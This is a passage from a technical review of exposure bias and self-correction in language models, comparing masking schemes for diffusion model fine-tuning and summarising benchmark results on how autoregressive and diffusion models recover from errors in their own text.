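| Random masks, loss reweighted (CART) | 35.9 | 37.9 | 38.9 |
| Masks and weights chosen by the model's signals (GoldiMask) | 38.3 | 40.5 | 44.3 |

Sun and colleagues found that random masking can make a model worse at MATH, and the same happened here on two of the three models. But the CART row shows that the damage doesn't depend only on what the model can see. CART weights each hidden token's loss by how close the token is to visible text. That change alone recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on Dream and LLaDA 1.5, even though the models could still see future tokens.

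Mualem and colleagues' method, GoldiMask, hides extra tokens and then reveals the ones that should help most in predicting the rest, wherever they are in the response. It also reweights the loss. It did better than the untuned models on all three.

This partly revives the explanation that Blockwise SFT helps because of where it applies the loss. Its targets always lie within one block of a complete prefix, so they are fairly close to visible text. CART's weights also take this closeness into account. Random masking at high rates makes the model predict tokens far from any visible text. Comparing Blockwise SFT with CART on the same data would test the explanation directly.

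### Large models do well with random masks

Results from iLLaDA, which Nie and colleagues fine-tuned with random masks and which writes block by block, suggest that visible future tokens do no serious harm. It did well on MATH as well as GSM8K, scoring 56.7% on MATH, up from 42.2% for LLaDA. Its scores also generally improved as fine-tuning continued for 12 passes over 25 billion tokens, whereas Sun and colleagues found that random masking gave worse results when they repeated a much smaller dataset.

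*LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) reports a similar result for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 7 million examples using ordinary SFT with random masks. The model outscored an SDAR model of the same size on all four reasoning tests and three of four coding tests, although SDAR, by design, never sees a later block.

Neither comparison is controlled. iLLaDA was pretrained on over five times as much text as LLaDA, and the two 30-billion-parameter models differ in many ways besides masking. These results show only that a model can see future tokens in fine-tuning and still reason well. Blockwise SFT might have made either model better.

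### Perplexity at each block size

Jain measured the effect of the training masks without using a benchmark's scoring rules. The models in these experiments share one architecture and learned from plain text, with no instruction tuning, so the results concern training in general, not SFT. Each model's perplexity (lower is better) depends on the size of the blocks in which it predicts the text.

| Block size when tested | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
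|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masks over the whole text | 106.6 | 52.5 | 37.2 | 34.5 | 31.9 |
| Trained on blocks of 4 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 38.6 |
| Trained on blocks of 16 | 33.1 | 30.3 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| Trained on many block sizes | 24.8 | 27.5 | 31.0 | 32.5 | 33.7 |

These figures are for the One Billion Word corpus. An autoregressive model of the same size scored 22.9.

Small blocks should be easier to predict than large ones, because the model sees more of the preceding text for each token. But the perplexity of the model with random masks more than triples as blocks shrink from 128 tokens to one, so it is failing to use the complete prefix, which would help any competent left-to-right model. The model trained on many block sizes (Jain's own method) improves steadily as the blocks shrink.

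The penalty is much smaller at the block sizes that LLaDA uses. With blocks of 32 tokens, random masks give a perplexity of 34.5, about 11% above the best model in the table. This may partly explain why iLLaDA can use random masking without much harm. However, these texts are only 128 tokens long, so a block of 32 is a quarter of the text. In a response of several thousand tokens, a block would be a tiny fraction of the text, and the decoder's contexts would be correspondingly rarer in training.

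Some of Jain's other runs resemble fine-tuning more closely. One model spent the first 85% of its training on random masks and the last 15% on blocks of varying size. Its perplexity was 30.8 at block size 1 and 32.3 at block size 128, so a fairly short period of training on suitable contexts removed nearly all of the damage. Training on the same mix of blocks from the start gave 28.5 and 43.1, so starting with random masks clearly helped for large blocks. This fits the practice of pretraining on random masks and adapting to the decoder's contexts afterwards.

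### What fine-tuning never hides

A drawback of matching the decoder in training is that the model gets no practice at anything the decoder doesn't do. For example, standard SFT for diffusion models masks only the response, so the model never has to fill in a prompt.

In *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) had LLaDA and Dream write their own instructions for GSM8K. They put 128 masks at the start of the prompt, included 16 solved examples, and had the model fill in the masks. LLaDA filled most of them with end-of-text tokens, probably because of SFT. Developers pad short responses with those tokens, so the model often learns to predict them for masks past the end of a response. Adding the model-written text to the solved examples lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 69.8% for LLaDA and from 79.3% to 54.3% for Dream.

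They then fine-tuned LLaDA on a dataset for grading written answers, with masks either only in the response or in both the prompt and the response. Each model filled in part of a grading prompt and used the completed prompt to grade new answers. On BigGenBench, a varied set of 2,780 grading tasks, the rank correlation with the reference grades was 0.08 for the public model, 0.41 after response-only masking and 0.55 after masking both prompt and response. In one prompt, a model replaced the descriptions of a five-point scale with numbers such as 1.2, 1.8 and 4.8. These seemingly nonsensical descriptions encouraged the model to give decimal scores, which agreed better with human ones.

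The case for masking the prompt is weaker on SummEval, a test of grading summaries. In the paper's results table, masking only the response scored slightly higher than masking the prompt too (0.50 against 0.47), but the text gives the opposite order. Masking everything first and then only the response scored highest, at 0.54. Some of the grading ability evidently comes from training on grading prompts, whether or not any of the prompt is masked.

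Blockwise SFT could cause a similar loss of ability. It never shows the model a later block, so the model gets no practice in filling a gap to fit the text that follows, as it must when a programmer wants to insert a line into an existing function. Diffusion models are naturally suited to this task, and random masking regularly trains them to do it. Sun and colleagues tested only maths problems that the model answered from left to right, which wouldn't reveal such a loss.

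## Do autoregressive models recover from errors in their own text?

For an autoregressive model, the harm done by a slip depends on how long its effects last. Suppose the model is always either on track or off track. At each step it goes off track with probability $e$, and once off track it returns with probability $r$. Let $s$ be the long-run share of time it spends off track. Over a long text it must leave the track as often as it returns, so $(1-s)\,e=s\,r$, which gives

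$$s=\frac{e}{e+r}.$$

With $e=0.01$, the share depends heavily on the return rate:

| Return rate $r$ | Average length of a lapse | Long-run share of time off track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 91% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 50% |
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 17% |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 4.8% |

If $r$ is 0, one error spoils everything after it, and the total loss grows with the square of the length. If $r$ is 0.2, the loss grows this way for only about five steps, then grows linearly. The second row is the bit-copying task, in which only another error can undo an error. So the dispute about exposure bias is largely about the value of $r$. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* in effect assumes that $r$ is 0, because in its measure of quality later tokens never undo an earlier error. That suits comparison with a reference text, where a wrong 14 remains an error even if the next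 line corrects it, but not grading by final answer, which can still be right after the correction.

### Swapping the prefix

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's own prefixes damage its writing. If they do, the model should write much better after a correct prefix. The researchers trained a transformer, tiny by today's standards, on Wikipedia articles with teacher forcing. They then had it continue four kinds of text: real articles, its own output, real articles with the words shuffled, and random words. Its continuations of real text and of its own output looked equally good. After shuffled words it went back to fairly normal sentences, and even after random words its output had basic grammar. The researchers call this ability self-recovery.

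They then measured the harm with two ratios. For EB-M, the model writes 20 words, and a standard metric $f$, such as BLEU, scores their quality or diversity:

$$\text{EB-M}=\frac{f(\text{continuations of real prefixes})}{f(\text{continuations of own prefixes})}.$$

EB-C looks at a single next word. If $d$ is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities and the true ones, then

$$\text{EB-C}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{own prefixes}}[d]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real prefixes}}[d]}.$$

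A value above 1 means that the model does worse when continuing its own text. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real articles, so for EB-C a large transformer served as the data source and a smaller one was trained on its output.

| Prefix | Length in words | EB-M (BLEU) | EB-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 20 | 0.998 | 1.019 |
| Model's own | 100 | 1.003 | 1.009 |
| Shuffled | 20 | 1.059 | 1.885 |
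| Shuffled | 100 | 1.112 | 1.926 |

With the model's own prefixes, no version of either ratio exceeded 1.03, and the harm hardly grew with length. Shuffled prefixes did more harm, but the ratios fell towards 1 when the model wrote some more words before the scoring began. Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations of 60-word prefixes 3.61 when the prefix was real and 3.59 when the model had written it.

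*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, an earlier version of the study, explains why severe exposure bias may be unlikely. Suppose texts consist of two letters, each equally likely to be A or B. A model writes A first 90% of the time, and its prediction of the second letter is off by 0.4 after an A and exactly right after a B. Its average error is 0.2 on real text and 0.36 on its own, so EB-C is 1.8. But teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model. A model that predicts better after B has probably seen more texts that begin with B, so it should also write B first more often. A model that samples from its own probabilities therefore tends to produce the kinds of text it saw most in training. The argument is weaker for a model that always picks the most probable token, because that can lead to repetitive loops that are rare in real text.

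A ratio near 1 doesn't mean the writing is good. He and colleagues point out that a model that picks each word independently of the others would pass their test. They also tested ScratchGAN, which trains without teacher forcing. It mostly scored below 1 on EB-C, which means it did better after its own text than after real text. Yet it wrote worse text than models trained with teacher forcing.

The ratios are also much smaller than the excess accumulated error that Arora and colleagues measured in GPT-2, which was 39% with ordinary sampling. Their texts were up to 512 tokens long, and their error measure has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. The small model in the EB-C test also performed poorly after correct prefixes, so any extra harm looks proportionally small.

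Audio models may recover from their own errors less well than text models. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports a considerable drop in quality when a model that cleans up noisy speech has to continue from its own audio tokens instead of those of the clean recording. The model predicts several tokens at once for each moment of sound, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. However, He and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead when the task has one reference answer. In translation, the first words of the reference reveal much of the rest, and the earlier tokens of the clean recording may do the same in speech enhancement.

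### Errors that a model could correct but doesn't

Almost any sensible continuation will do in open-ended prose, but in a calculation the model has to notice that a number is wrong. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own response, which the model then continues. In one example, the model is asked what 1+1 makes. When its own response already contained "The answer is 3", it stopped without correcting it, but when the same words came from the user, it explained that the answer was 2.

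Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}},$$

where accuracy is the share of cases that end with the right answer. A model that corrects both equally well has a blind spot of 0. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the average was 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a leading commercial model in 2025.

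Simply adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average. These are the average accuracies of the 14 models, in percent:

| | Trivial questions | GSM8K solutions | Real errors from harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the model's response | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Same, with "Wait" added | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

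So the models could usually have fixed the mistake but didn't check for it. Every test item contains an error, though, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Part of the gap may also arise because a model is more likely to rework a problem when it starts a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from the effect of who made the mistake.

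*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) also concludes that models mainly fail to notice errors as they write. It covers four families of open models and 27,568 altered continuations. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the test located the error for them, so failing to notice errors can't be the only difficulty.

### Correcting, ignoring and following an error

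A correct final answer doesn't show whether the model corrected an error or never used it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They classified each result as self-correction (the model points out the error), silent bypass (it reaches the right answer without mentioning the error) or propagation (it ends with a wrong answer). For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 27% of results were self-correction, 45% silent bypass and 28% propagation.

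The boundary between self-correction and bypass is unreliable. When Jia and Mu changed the instructions to the model that sorted the continuations, the share of bypass among those with correct answers went from 4% to 89%. Propagation is a much more reliable category, and human annotators agreed with the propagation labels 96% of the time. The next table gives propagation rates on GSM8K, on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks).

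| | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B (a reasoning model) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Errors spread more on tasks that the model finds harder. The BIG-Bench Hard figures are probably too high, since annotators found propagation in 24% of a random sample of Gemma's continuations, while the labels gave 44%. But the pattern also holds within MMLU, where Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. A changed number or operator misled Gemma in 3.9% of GSM8K continuations and 64.5% of those in a harder arithmetic task.

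In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for only 0.8%. But these figures are pooled, and the type of error matters a great deal when the error feeds directly into the calculation. In the hard arithmetic task, changed numbers propagated 64.5% of the time and misleading statements only 18.6%.

Jia and Mu's results also conflict with the two-state model in one respect. If $r$ were constant, errors would propagate less often when more steps remained, because the model would have more chances to recover. They found the opposite, with 19.7% propagation when one or two steps remained and 41.0% when nine or more did. This is partly because harder problems have longer solutions. An error may also become harder to undo once later steps depend on it, in which case $r$ would be highest immediately after the error.

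Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, may correct an error in the final answer without correcting it in the thinking. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3+4=6 into the thinking and checked its conclusion and the final answer separately. With three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the thinking reached a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right in 55–78% of GSM8K cases, while the thinking itself recovered in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B's thinking recovered in 42.7% of cases, and another 20.1% were corrected only in the final answer.

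### Why the same test gives 2% and 96%

The studies disagree widely about how well models recover from errors on GSM8K. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had a larger model introduce an error, and let the original model finish. The table compares their result for one model with those of Jia and Mu and of Tsui.

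| Study | Model | Injected error | Right answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu | Gemma 2 9B | One number or operator changed in a step | 96% |
| Jia and Mu | Llama 3.1 8B | One number or operator changed in a step | 88% |
| Silver and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B | Number, operator or phrase changed in the first 100 tokens | 12% |
| Tsui | Llama 3.1 8B | Solution rewritten to lead to a wrong answer | 2% |

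The same Llama model appears near the top and at the bottom. Jia and Mu counted only problems the model had already solved, but this can't explain such a large gap. A likelier reason is how far the error had spread. If "5+3=8" becomes "5−3=8", the next step can still use the 8. In an example from Silver and colleagues, the wrong overtime rate had already been used to calculate the wrong pay. None of the three studies directly varies how far the error spreads, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, many cases of silent bypass needed no recovery.

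Larger models recovered much more often in the tests by Silver and colleagues. After an error in their own GSM8K solutions, the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters solved 9–12% of the problems, two with about 70 billion solved 42–43%, and R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved 89%. Without the errors, all of them scored between 88% and 96%. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved 66% when continuing its own altered text but only 24% when continuing another model's. Its self-checking seems to depend on the text being in its own style.

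Models sometimes recover more often on harder problems. Nearly every model that Silver and colleagues tested recovered more often on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, relative to its score without errors. In its thinking, Qwen3-4B recovered from 81.9% of the mistakes that Phan and colleagues inserted on MATH-500, about twice its rate on GSM8K. The competition problems in MATH-500 need longer solutions, which may give models more room to go back and check.

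Experiments with injected errors measure how well a model corrects mistakes it wouldn't usually make, so they may not show how well it corrects its own. We can calculate from Phan and colleagues' GSM8K results without inserted mistakes that when a model's thinking ended wrong, its final answer was right only 5–11% of the time. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught 4.3–10.8% of them. Neither figure estimates $r$, because both start from errors that the model had already failed to correct, but they suggest that the errors left in finished text are mostly ones the model can't recognize even when they are presented as someone else's.

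### Recovering or forgetting?

A model that ignores what it has just written recovers from every error immediately. Silent bypass is a mild form of this. It is useful in a maths problem because the model can still work from the question, but it would do damage in a long story or program, where the earlier text is the only record of what has been decided.

Li, Liu and Wang (2026) argue in *When Noise Lowers the Loss* that music models forget. They replaced part of a 15-second recording with white noise and measured the loss of MusicGen, which represents music as audio tokens. The loss jumped for about five tokens, or a tenth of a second, then fell and stayed low until the noise ended. Longer stretches of noise therefore gave a lower loss for the whole recording. When the music resumed, the loss fluctuated around its normal level. They call this the Context Amnesia Effect because the model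 seems to lose access to the earlier music.

This raises a doubt about the shuffled-prefix experiments. EB-M scores only the new words, so fluent text unrelated to the prefix would count as recovery. But white noise is easy to predict, and once it has begun, even a model that remembers everything before it would reasonably predict more noise. The experiment also supplied every token, so it didn't test whether the model could return from noise to normal text when generating its own tokens. It shows how quickly a model adapts to bad context, which is a reason to expect a low $r$ when a model's own text degenerates into something regular, such as repetition.

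Phan and colleagues come closer to testing whether reasoning models recover by ignoring their corrupted thinking. They wrote new problems to rule out memorised answers. In another test they removed the question, leaving the model with only its corrupted thinking, and in a third they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Hidden correction persisted in every test, so these models weren't just discarding their thinking and solving the problem again from the question.

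### Training data that contain corrections

Model size, the task and the kind of error all affect $r$, but a developer who is fine-tuning a given model for a given task can mostly change only the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in eight fine-tuning datasets. The median response contained none in the five ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of text written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning on polished answers therefore gives a model almost no examples of text that makes an error and then corrects it.

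To test whether this causes the blind spot, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 5,306 reasoning traces that include corrections, for two passes. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces weren't about maths, yet the model became better at correcting maths errors, so it had apparently learned a general habit. These are its accuracies, in percent:

| | Trivial questions | GSM8K solutions | Real errors from harder maths |
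|---|---|---|---|
| Error in its own response, before | 13.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Error in its own response, after | 61.9 | 36.3 | 23.2 |
| Error in the user's message, before | 79.7 | 65.2 | 18.1 |
| Error in the user's message, after | 67.8 | 55.6 | 29.5 |

Part of the 76% comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets, which also shrinks the ratio. But the effect is small. If accuracy on the user's errors had stayed the same, the GSM8K blind spot would still have fallen from 97% to 44%.

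Reasoning models, which learn from many such traces, have little or no blind spot, and in some tests the measured blind spot is slightly negative. Even so, a model that can correct its errors doesn't always do so. After an error in its own response, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 84% of the time with its optional thinking stage and 12% without it. Adding "Wait" raised the accuracy without thinking to 87%.

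Tsui's fine-tuning did not replace any of the reference text with the model's own. When a reference response contains an error followed by its correction, teacher forcing puts the error in the context and trains the model to produce the correction. This avoids the problem with scheduled sampling, whose targets ignore the error. But ordinary SFT also trains the model to write the error, so $e$ may rise along with $r$. Since $s$ depends only on the ratio of the two, the fine-tuning still helps if $r$ rises by a larger factor than $e$. Tsui's benchmark can't show whether it did, because the benchmark uses supplied errors and doesn't count those the fine-tuned model makes.

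## Do diffusion language models correct their own wrong tokens?

An autoregressive model that has written "3×4=14" can correct the error only in later text, whereas a masked diffusion model could change the 14 itself. At every decoding step, the network takes the whole response as input and outputs probabilities for every position, including those it has already filled. At a later step, when more of the working has been filled in, it might assign a high probability to 12 at the position that holds 14.

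Standard decoding discards those predictions and keeps every filled token fixed. The theory of masked diffusion justifies this because training only hides tokens, so any visible token must be the original, and the ideal prediction at its position is a copy of it. At inference, the visible tokens are the model's own guesses, so this reasoning no longer applies.

### Predictions that training ignores

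A diffusion language model's predictions at filled positions may be of little use to a decoder. LLaDA's loss covers only hidden positions, so training doesn't directly shape the output at visible ones. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that this gives a model no signal for telling right visible tokens from wrong ones. In its example, a model is as confident in an undefined variable `j` as in the correct `i`. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) concludes that a model's confidence in tokens it has already written is an unreliable way to find errors.

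However, some evidence suggests that diffusion language models can detect wrong tokens. *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a pretrained model for text and images gave artificially altered tokens much lower probabilities than correct ones, on average over 2,000 samples. But an arbitrary alteration is easier to detect than one of the model's own errors, which is in the text because the model gave it a high probability.

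### Right answers that disappear

Random masking ignores the order in which the decoder builds up a response. He, Renz and colleagues (2025), in *MDPO*, argue that the model therefore doesn't learn how to get from a blank response to a good one. At each step, a diffusion model predicts every hidden token and so produces a complete draft. Their evidence comes from grading these drafts, 256 for each response. They tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

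| | Right at the end | Right in some earlier draft, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 18.2% | 9.8% |
| Countdown | 38.7% | 6.2% |

The right answers often appeared early and in short, interrupted runs of steps. The decoder never changes a token after finalizing it, so at least part of each lost answer must have been provisional. The model replaced that part once it had more of its own text as context.

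That text may have misled the model, as the theory of exposure bias suggests. The model may also have reached the right answer by chance, since a model that switches between several answers over 256 steps will sometimes land on the right one. A decoder would gain these 9.8 points if it knew when to stop. Generating text in blocks of 128 tokens instead of all at once gained far more, raising MATH-500 accuracy to 39.4%.

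Their remedy, also called MDPO, is reinforcement learning on the decoder's own steps. It rewards a step if its draft is better than the previous one and if the drafts after it are good, compared with seven other attempts at the same problem. After 100 updates, the MATH-500 score rose from 39.4% to 42.8% for responses decoded in blocks and from 18.2% to 26.2% for responses decoded whole. But SFT with the same number of updates reached 41.8% and 25.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on training in the decoder's order. On Countdown, MDPO reached 71.1% and SFT 49.6%. By then, though, the MDPO model had mostly stopped writing out its working and gave an answer within ten steps, so the score is weak evidence that it had learned to keep a good draft.

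They also tried letting the decoder mask filled tokens again, without any training. Their rule tracks the highest confidence each position has reached and masks the positions where that value is lowest. The results are mixed, although they describe the gains as consistent. The rule raised Countdown accuracy from 38.7% to 45.7% when the model generated whole responses in 256 steps, but lowered it from 18.8% to 15.2% when the model generated in blocks with 128 steps. It also lowered the MDPO model's accuracy from 71.1% to 57.4%.

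### Is the reference still the right yardstick?

Pei and colleagues measure exposure bias in diffusion models more directly, with the ratio

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{static}}$ is the model's loss on the hidden tokens of a partly masked reference response. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}$, the model starts from a blank response and fills in tokens itself until the same share of tokens remains hidden, and the loss is again computed against the reference. With ordinary fine-tuning, the ratio of the two losses rises steeply as decoding goes on.

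This ratio isn't a fair measure when a prompt has more than one good response. For example, a model might have learned "new york" and "los angeles" perfectly. If the reference is "new york" and the word "new" is visible, the loss on the second word is zero. If the model has written "los" instead, it rightly gives "angeles" a probability of 1, and its loss against "york" is infinite. So the ratio can be infinite for a model that has made no mistakes, while a model that ignored its context completely would score exactly 1.

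We should also expect the ratio to rise during decoding whether or not the model makes errors, because the static loss falls as more reference tokens become visible and the model's own text has more chances to differ from the reference. The EB-C ratio for autoregressive models avoids this problem by using the true probabilities after the same prefix, but these are rarely known.

Pei and colleagues' method, MemDLM, has a flatter curve than ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison is more informative than either curve alone, since both models use the same references, but a model that was merely less confident would also have a flatter curve. For each example, MemDLM updates a small set of temporary weights on two successive denoising steps, then computes the ordinary loss with those weights. Every visible token in both steps comes from the reference, so the model still never trains on its own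 errors. The method did raise LLaDA2.1's accuracy from 47.4% to 57.0% on questions about 8,000-token documents, at about twice the training time. But these questions need only short answers, in which errors have little chance to build up.

### A decoder that revises

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revise, Don't Freeze*, tested what happens when the decoder does use the predictions at filled positions. With their decoder, D3IM, step $t$ of $T$ for a response of $L$ tokens goes as follows:

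1. The model predicts every position, filled or not. The probability of its top choice is its confidence there.
2. The decoder picks the $\lfloor Lt/T\rfloor$ positions with the highest confidence.
3. It writes the current predictions into those positions and masks all the others.

A response of 256 tokens written in 64 steps gains four visible tokens per step, as in ordinary decoding. But tokens that are already visible are not kept automatically. If the model has written 14 where 12 is correct, a later step may keep the 14, mask it again, or replace it directly with 12.

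Both decoders fit one formula. At each step, suppose that a token gets a fresh prediction with probability $a$, becomes a mask with probability $b$, and stays as it is with probability $c$, where $a+b+c=1$. To go from a visible share $v$ to a visible share $v'$, the probabilities must satisfy

$$b+c\,(1-v)=1-v'.$$

The ordinary decoder sets $b=0$. When it goes from 50% to 52% of tokens visible, $c=0.96$ and $a=0.04$. In theory, a fresh prediction at a visible position is always the same token. D3IM sets $c=0$, which gives $a=0.52$ and $b=0.48$ for the same step. Both decoders then choose positions by confidence instead of at random.

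With 64 steps, D3IM lowered the GSM8K accuracy of unmodified LLaDA-8B-Instruct from 55.3% to 48.0%. Accuracy also fell on MATH-500 and on two sets of programming problems, and taking more steps didn't close the gap.

Yu and colleagues attribute uncorrected errors to what they call preservation bias, a diffusion model's tendency to repeat its own wrong token when that token is visible. They measured this at positions the model had confidently filled with a wrong token, checking what it predicted there once the token was visible. The model repeated the wrong token 70.1% of the time, recovered the right one 9.2% of the time, and predicted another wrong token in the remaining cases.

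Some of that 70.1% may not be copying. The model chose the wrong token because the context made it likely. If the context has barely changed, the model would often choose the same token again even if it couldn't see its earlier choice.

Accuracy must have fallen because D3IM changed tokens it should have kept. Preservation can't explain the drop, since a model that always repeated its visible tokens with high confidence would behave under D3IM much as it does under the ordinary decoder. On one GSM8K problem, D3IM made 274 changes, mostly swapping words and digits for line breaks and back again. When Yu and colleagues allowed D3IM only to mask tokens again, not to overwrite them directly, the unmodified model's score on 200 GSM8K problems rose from 47.0% to 63.0%, slightly above the ordinary decoder's 59.5%. The model's untrained predictions at visible positions therefore keep many wrong tokens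 and replace some right ones.

### Training for the revising decoder

SCOPE, the training procedure that Yu and colleagues pair with D3IM, puts the model's own errors in the context:

1. Mask a random part of the text, usually around half.
2. Have the model fill in the masked positions, sampling somewhat more randomly than usual so that it makes more errors.
3. Keep the 30% of these tokens that the model is most confident in, and mask the rest again.
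4. Have the model predict again, and compute the loss against the reference at the positions it filled and at those still masked.

Half of the training examples skip this and use ordinary random masking. Yu and colleagues ran SCOPE for only 500 steps on general educational web text, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU. Afterwards the model repeated its wrong token 17.0% of the time and recovered the right one 50.2% of the time. The table gives percent accuracy with 64 decoding steps. Tolerator, another revising decoder, fills in a response and then checks and refines it.

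| Decoder | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after SCOPE | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after SCOPE | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.3 | 52.8 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| D3IM | 48.0 | 68.3 | 17.8 | 23.6 | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| Tolerator | 65.4 | 65.7 | 19.6 | 17.2 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

SCOPE helped only the decoder it was designed for. Continuing ordinary masked training for the same 500 steps left D3IM at 46.2% on GSM8K, so the gain comes from training on the model's own errors, not from extra training.

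The Tolerator row, however, weakens the case for SCOPE. Tolerator gained 10.1 points on GSM8K without any additional training, compared with 13 points for SCOPE and D3IM together. A model can evidently revise quite well without additional training if the decoder doesn't rely on its raw predictions at visible positions.

The GSM8K scores are also all low for this model. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.4% for the same LLaDA-8B-Instruct writing block by block, without any correction. Yu and colleagues had it write the whole response at once, four tokens per step, and even with 256 steps SCOPE and D3IM reached only 73.8%. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the unmodified model with the ordinary decoder was still ahead at 256 steps (39.2% against 36.6%). So revision here is partly repairing damage from a fast way of decoding. The results also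 come from single runs on one base model.

SCOPE shares a weakness with scheduled sampling because both pair the model's own words with the reference's targets. If both words of a city name are hidden and the model fills in only "los", the target for the second word is "york" half of the time. Ordinary training examples always pair "los □" with "angeles", but the network cannot tell the two kinds of example apart. If they are equally common, its best prediction gives "york" a probability of one quarter. In longer texts, the surrounding reference tokens usually show which city is meant. Still, this weakness may partly explain why SCOPE halved the HumanEval score under the ordinary decoder.

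### Rewriting, scoring and not looking

Other methods teach a model to correct itself in different ways.

| Method | What the model learns | What the decoder does | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | To replace its own errors in a partly masked text | Re-predicts every position at every step | Second pass in training |
| ProSeCo | To rewrite a complete draft | Adds correction passes between ordinary steps | Second pass in training, optional passes in use |
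| PRISM | To score each visible token | Masks the tokens with low scores again | A small extra output layer |
| Leave-one-out transformer | To predict each token without seeing it | Resamples the visible tokens in groups | 2.2 times the compute per pass |

ProSeCo, by Schiff and colleagues, adds a second loss to ordinary masked training. The model fills every position with its top prediction, then takes the resulting draft as input and learns to turn it into the reference. These drafts never contain masks, while ordinary training inputs nearly always do, so the network can distinguish the two tasks. This should largely avoid the "los york" problem.

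Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of LLaDA-8B on about 400 billion tokens, with these results in percent:

| | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 58.5 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 46.6 |
| ProSeCo training, ordinary decoder | 69.5 | 57.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
| ProSeCo training, with correction passes | 72.6 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 55.1 |

On every test except MBPP, most of the gain was present even without correction during decoding. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the second loss makes the model more robust to its own imperfect text or acts as a regulariser. Doubling the number of ordinary SFT steps didn't close the gap. Correction passes didn't work on the model with ordinary SFT, which fits the evidence that its predictions at visible positions carry little information. With correction, the model could also fill in four to eight tokens per step and match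 the best ordinary accuracy using a quarter to half of the compute.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, train a model to find errors and leave the replacement to ordinary decoding. Their method, PRISM, gives each visible token $y_i$ the score

$$g_i(y)=p\big(x_i=y_i \mid y \text{ with position } i \text{ hidden}\big),$$

the probability that the true token is the one now in place, given everything else. To learn it, the model fills one hidden position of a partly masked reference text, and the label is 1 if the token matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The proof that this works is short. Once we know the filled text and the position, we also know the masked text that it came from. The reference token at that position still has its ordinary distribution given the masked text, so the average label is exactly the score. It doesn't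 matter how good the model that filled the position was, which only affects how often each case comes up.

PRISM corrected 19 of the 26 syntax errors that LLaDA-8B made on HumanEval. With 1,024 steps, it raised HumanEval accuracy from 36.6% to 42.7%, but ReMDM, which masks visible tokens again at random, reached 42.5% and was slightly ahead on MBPP (32.9% against 32.3%). With 256 steps, PRISM led on both tests by about two points, so identifying which tokens are likely wrong seems to matter most when there are few steps to redo them.

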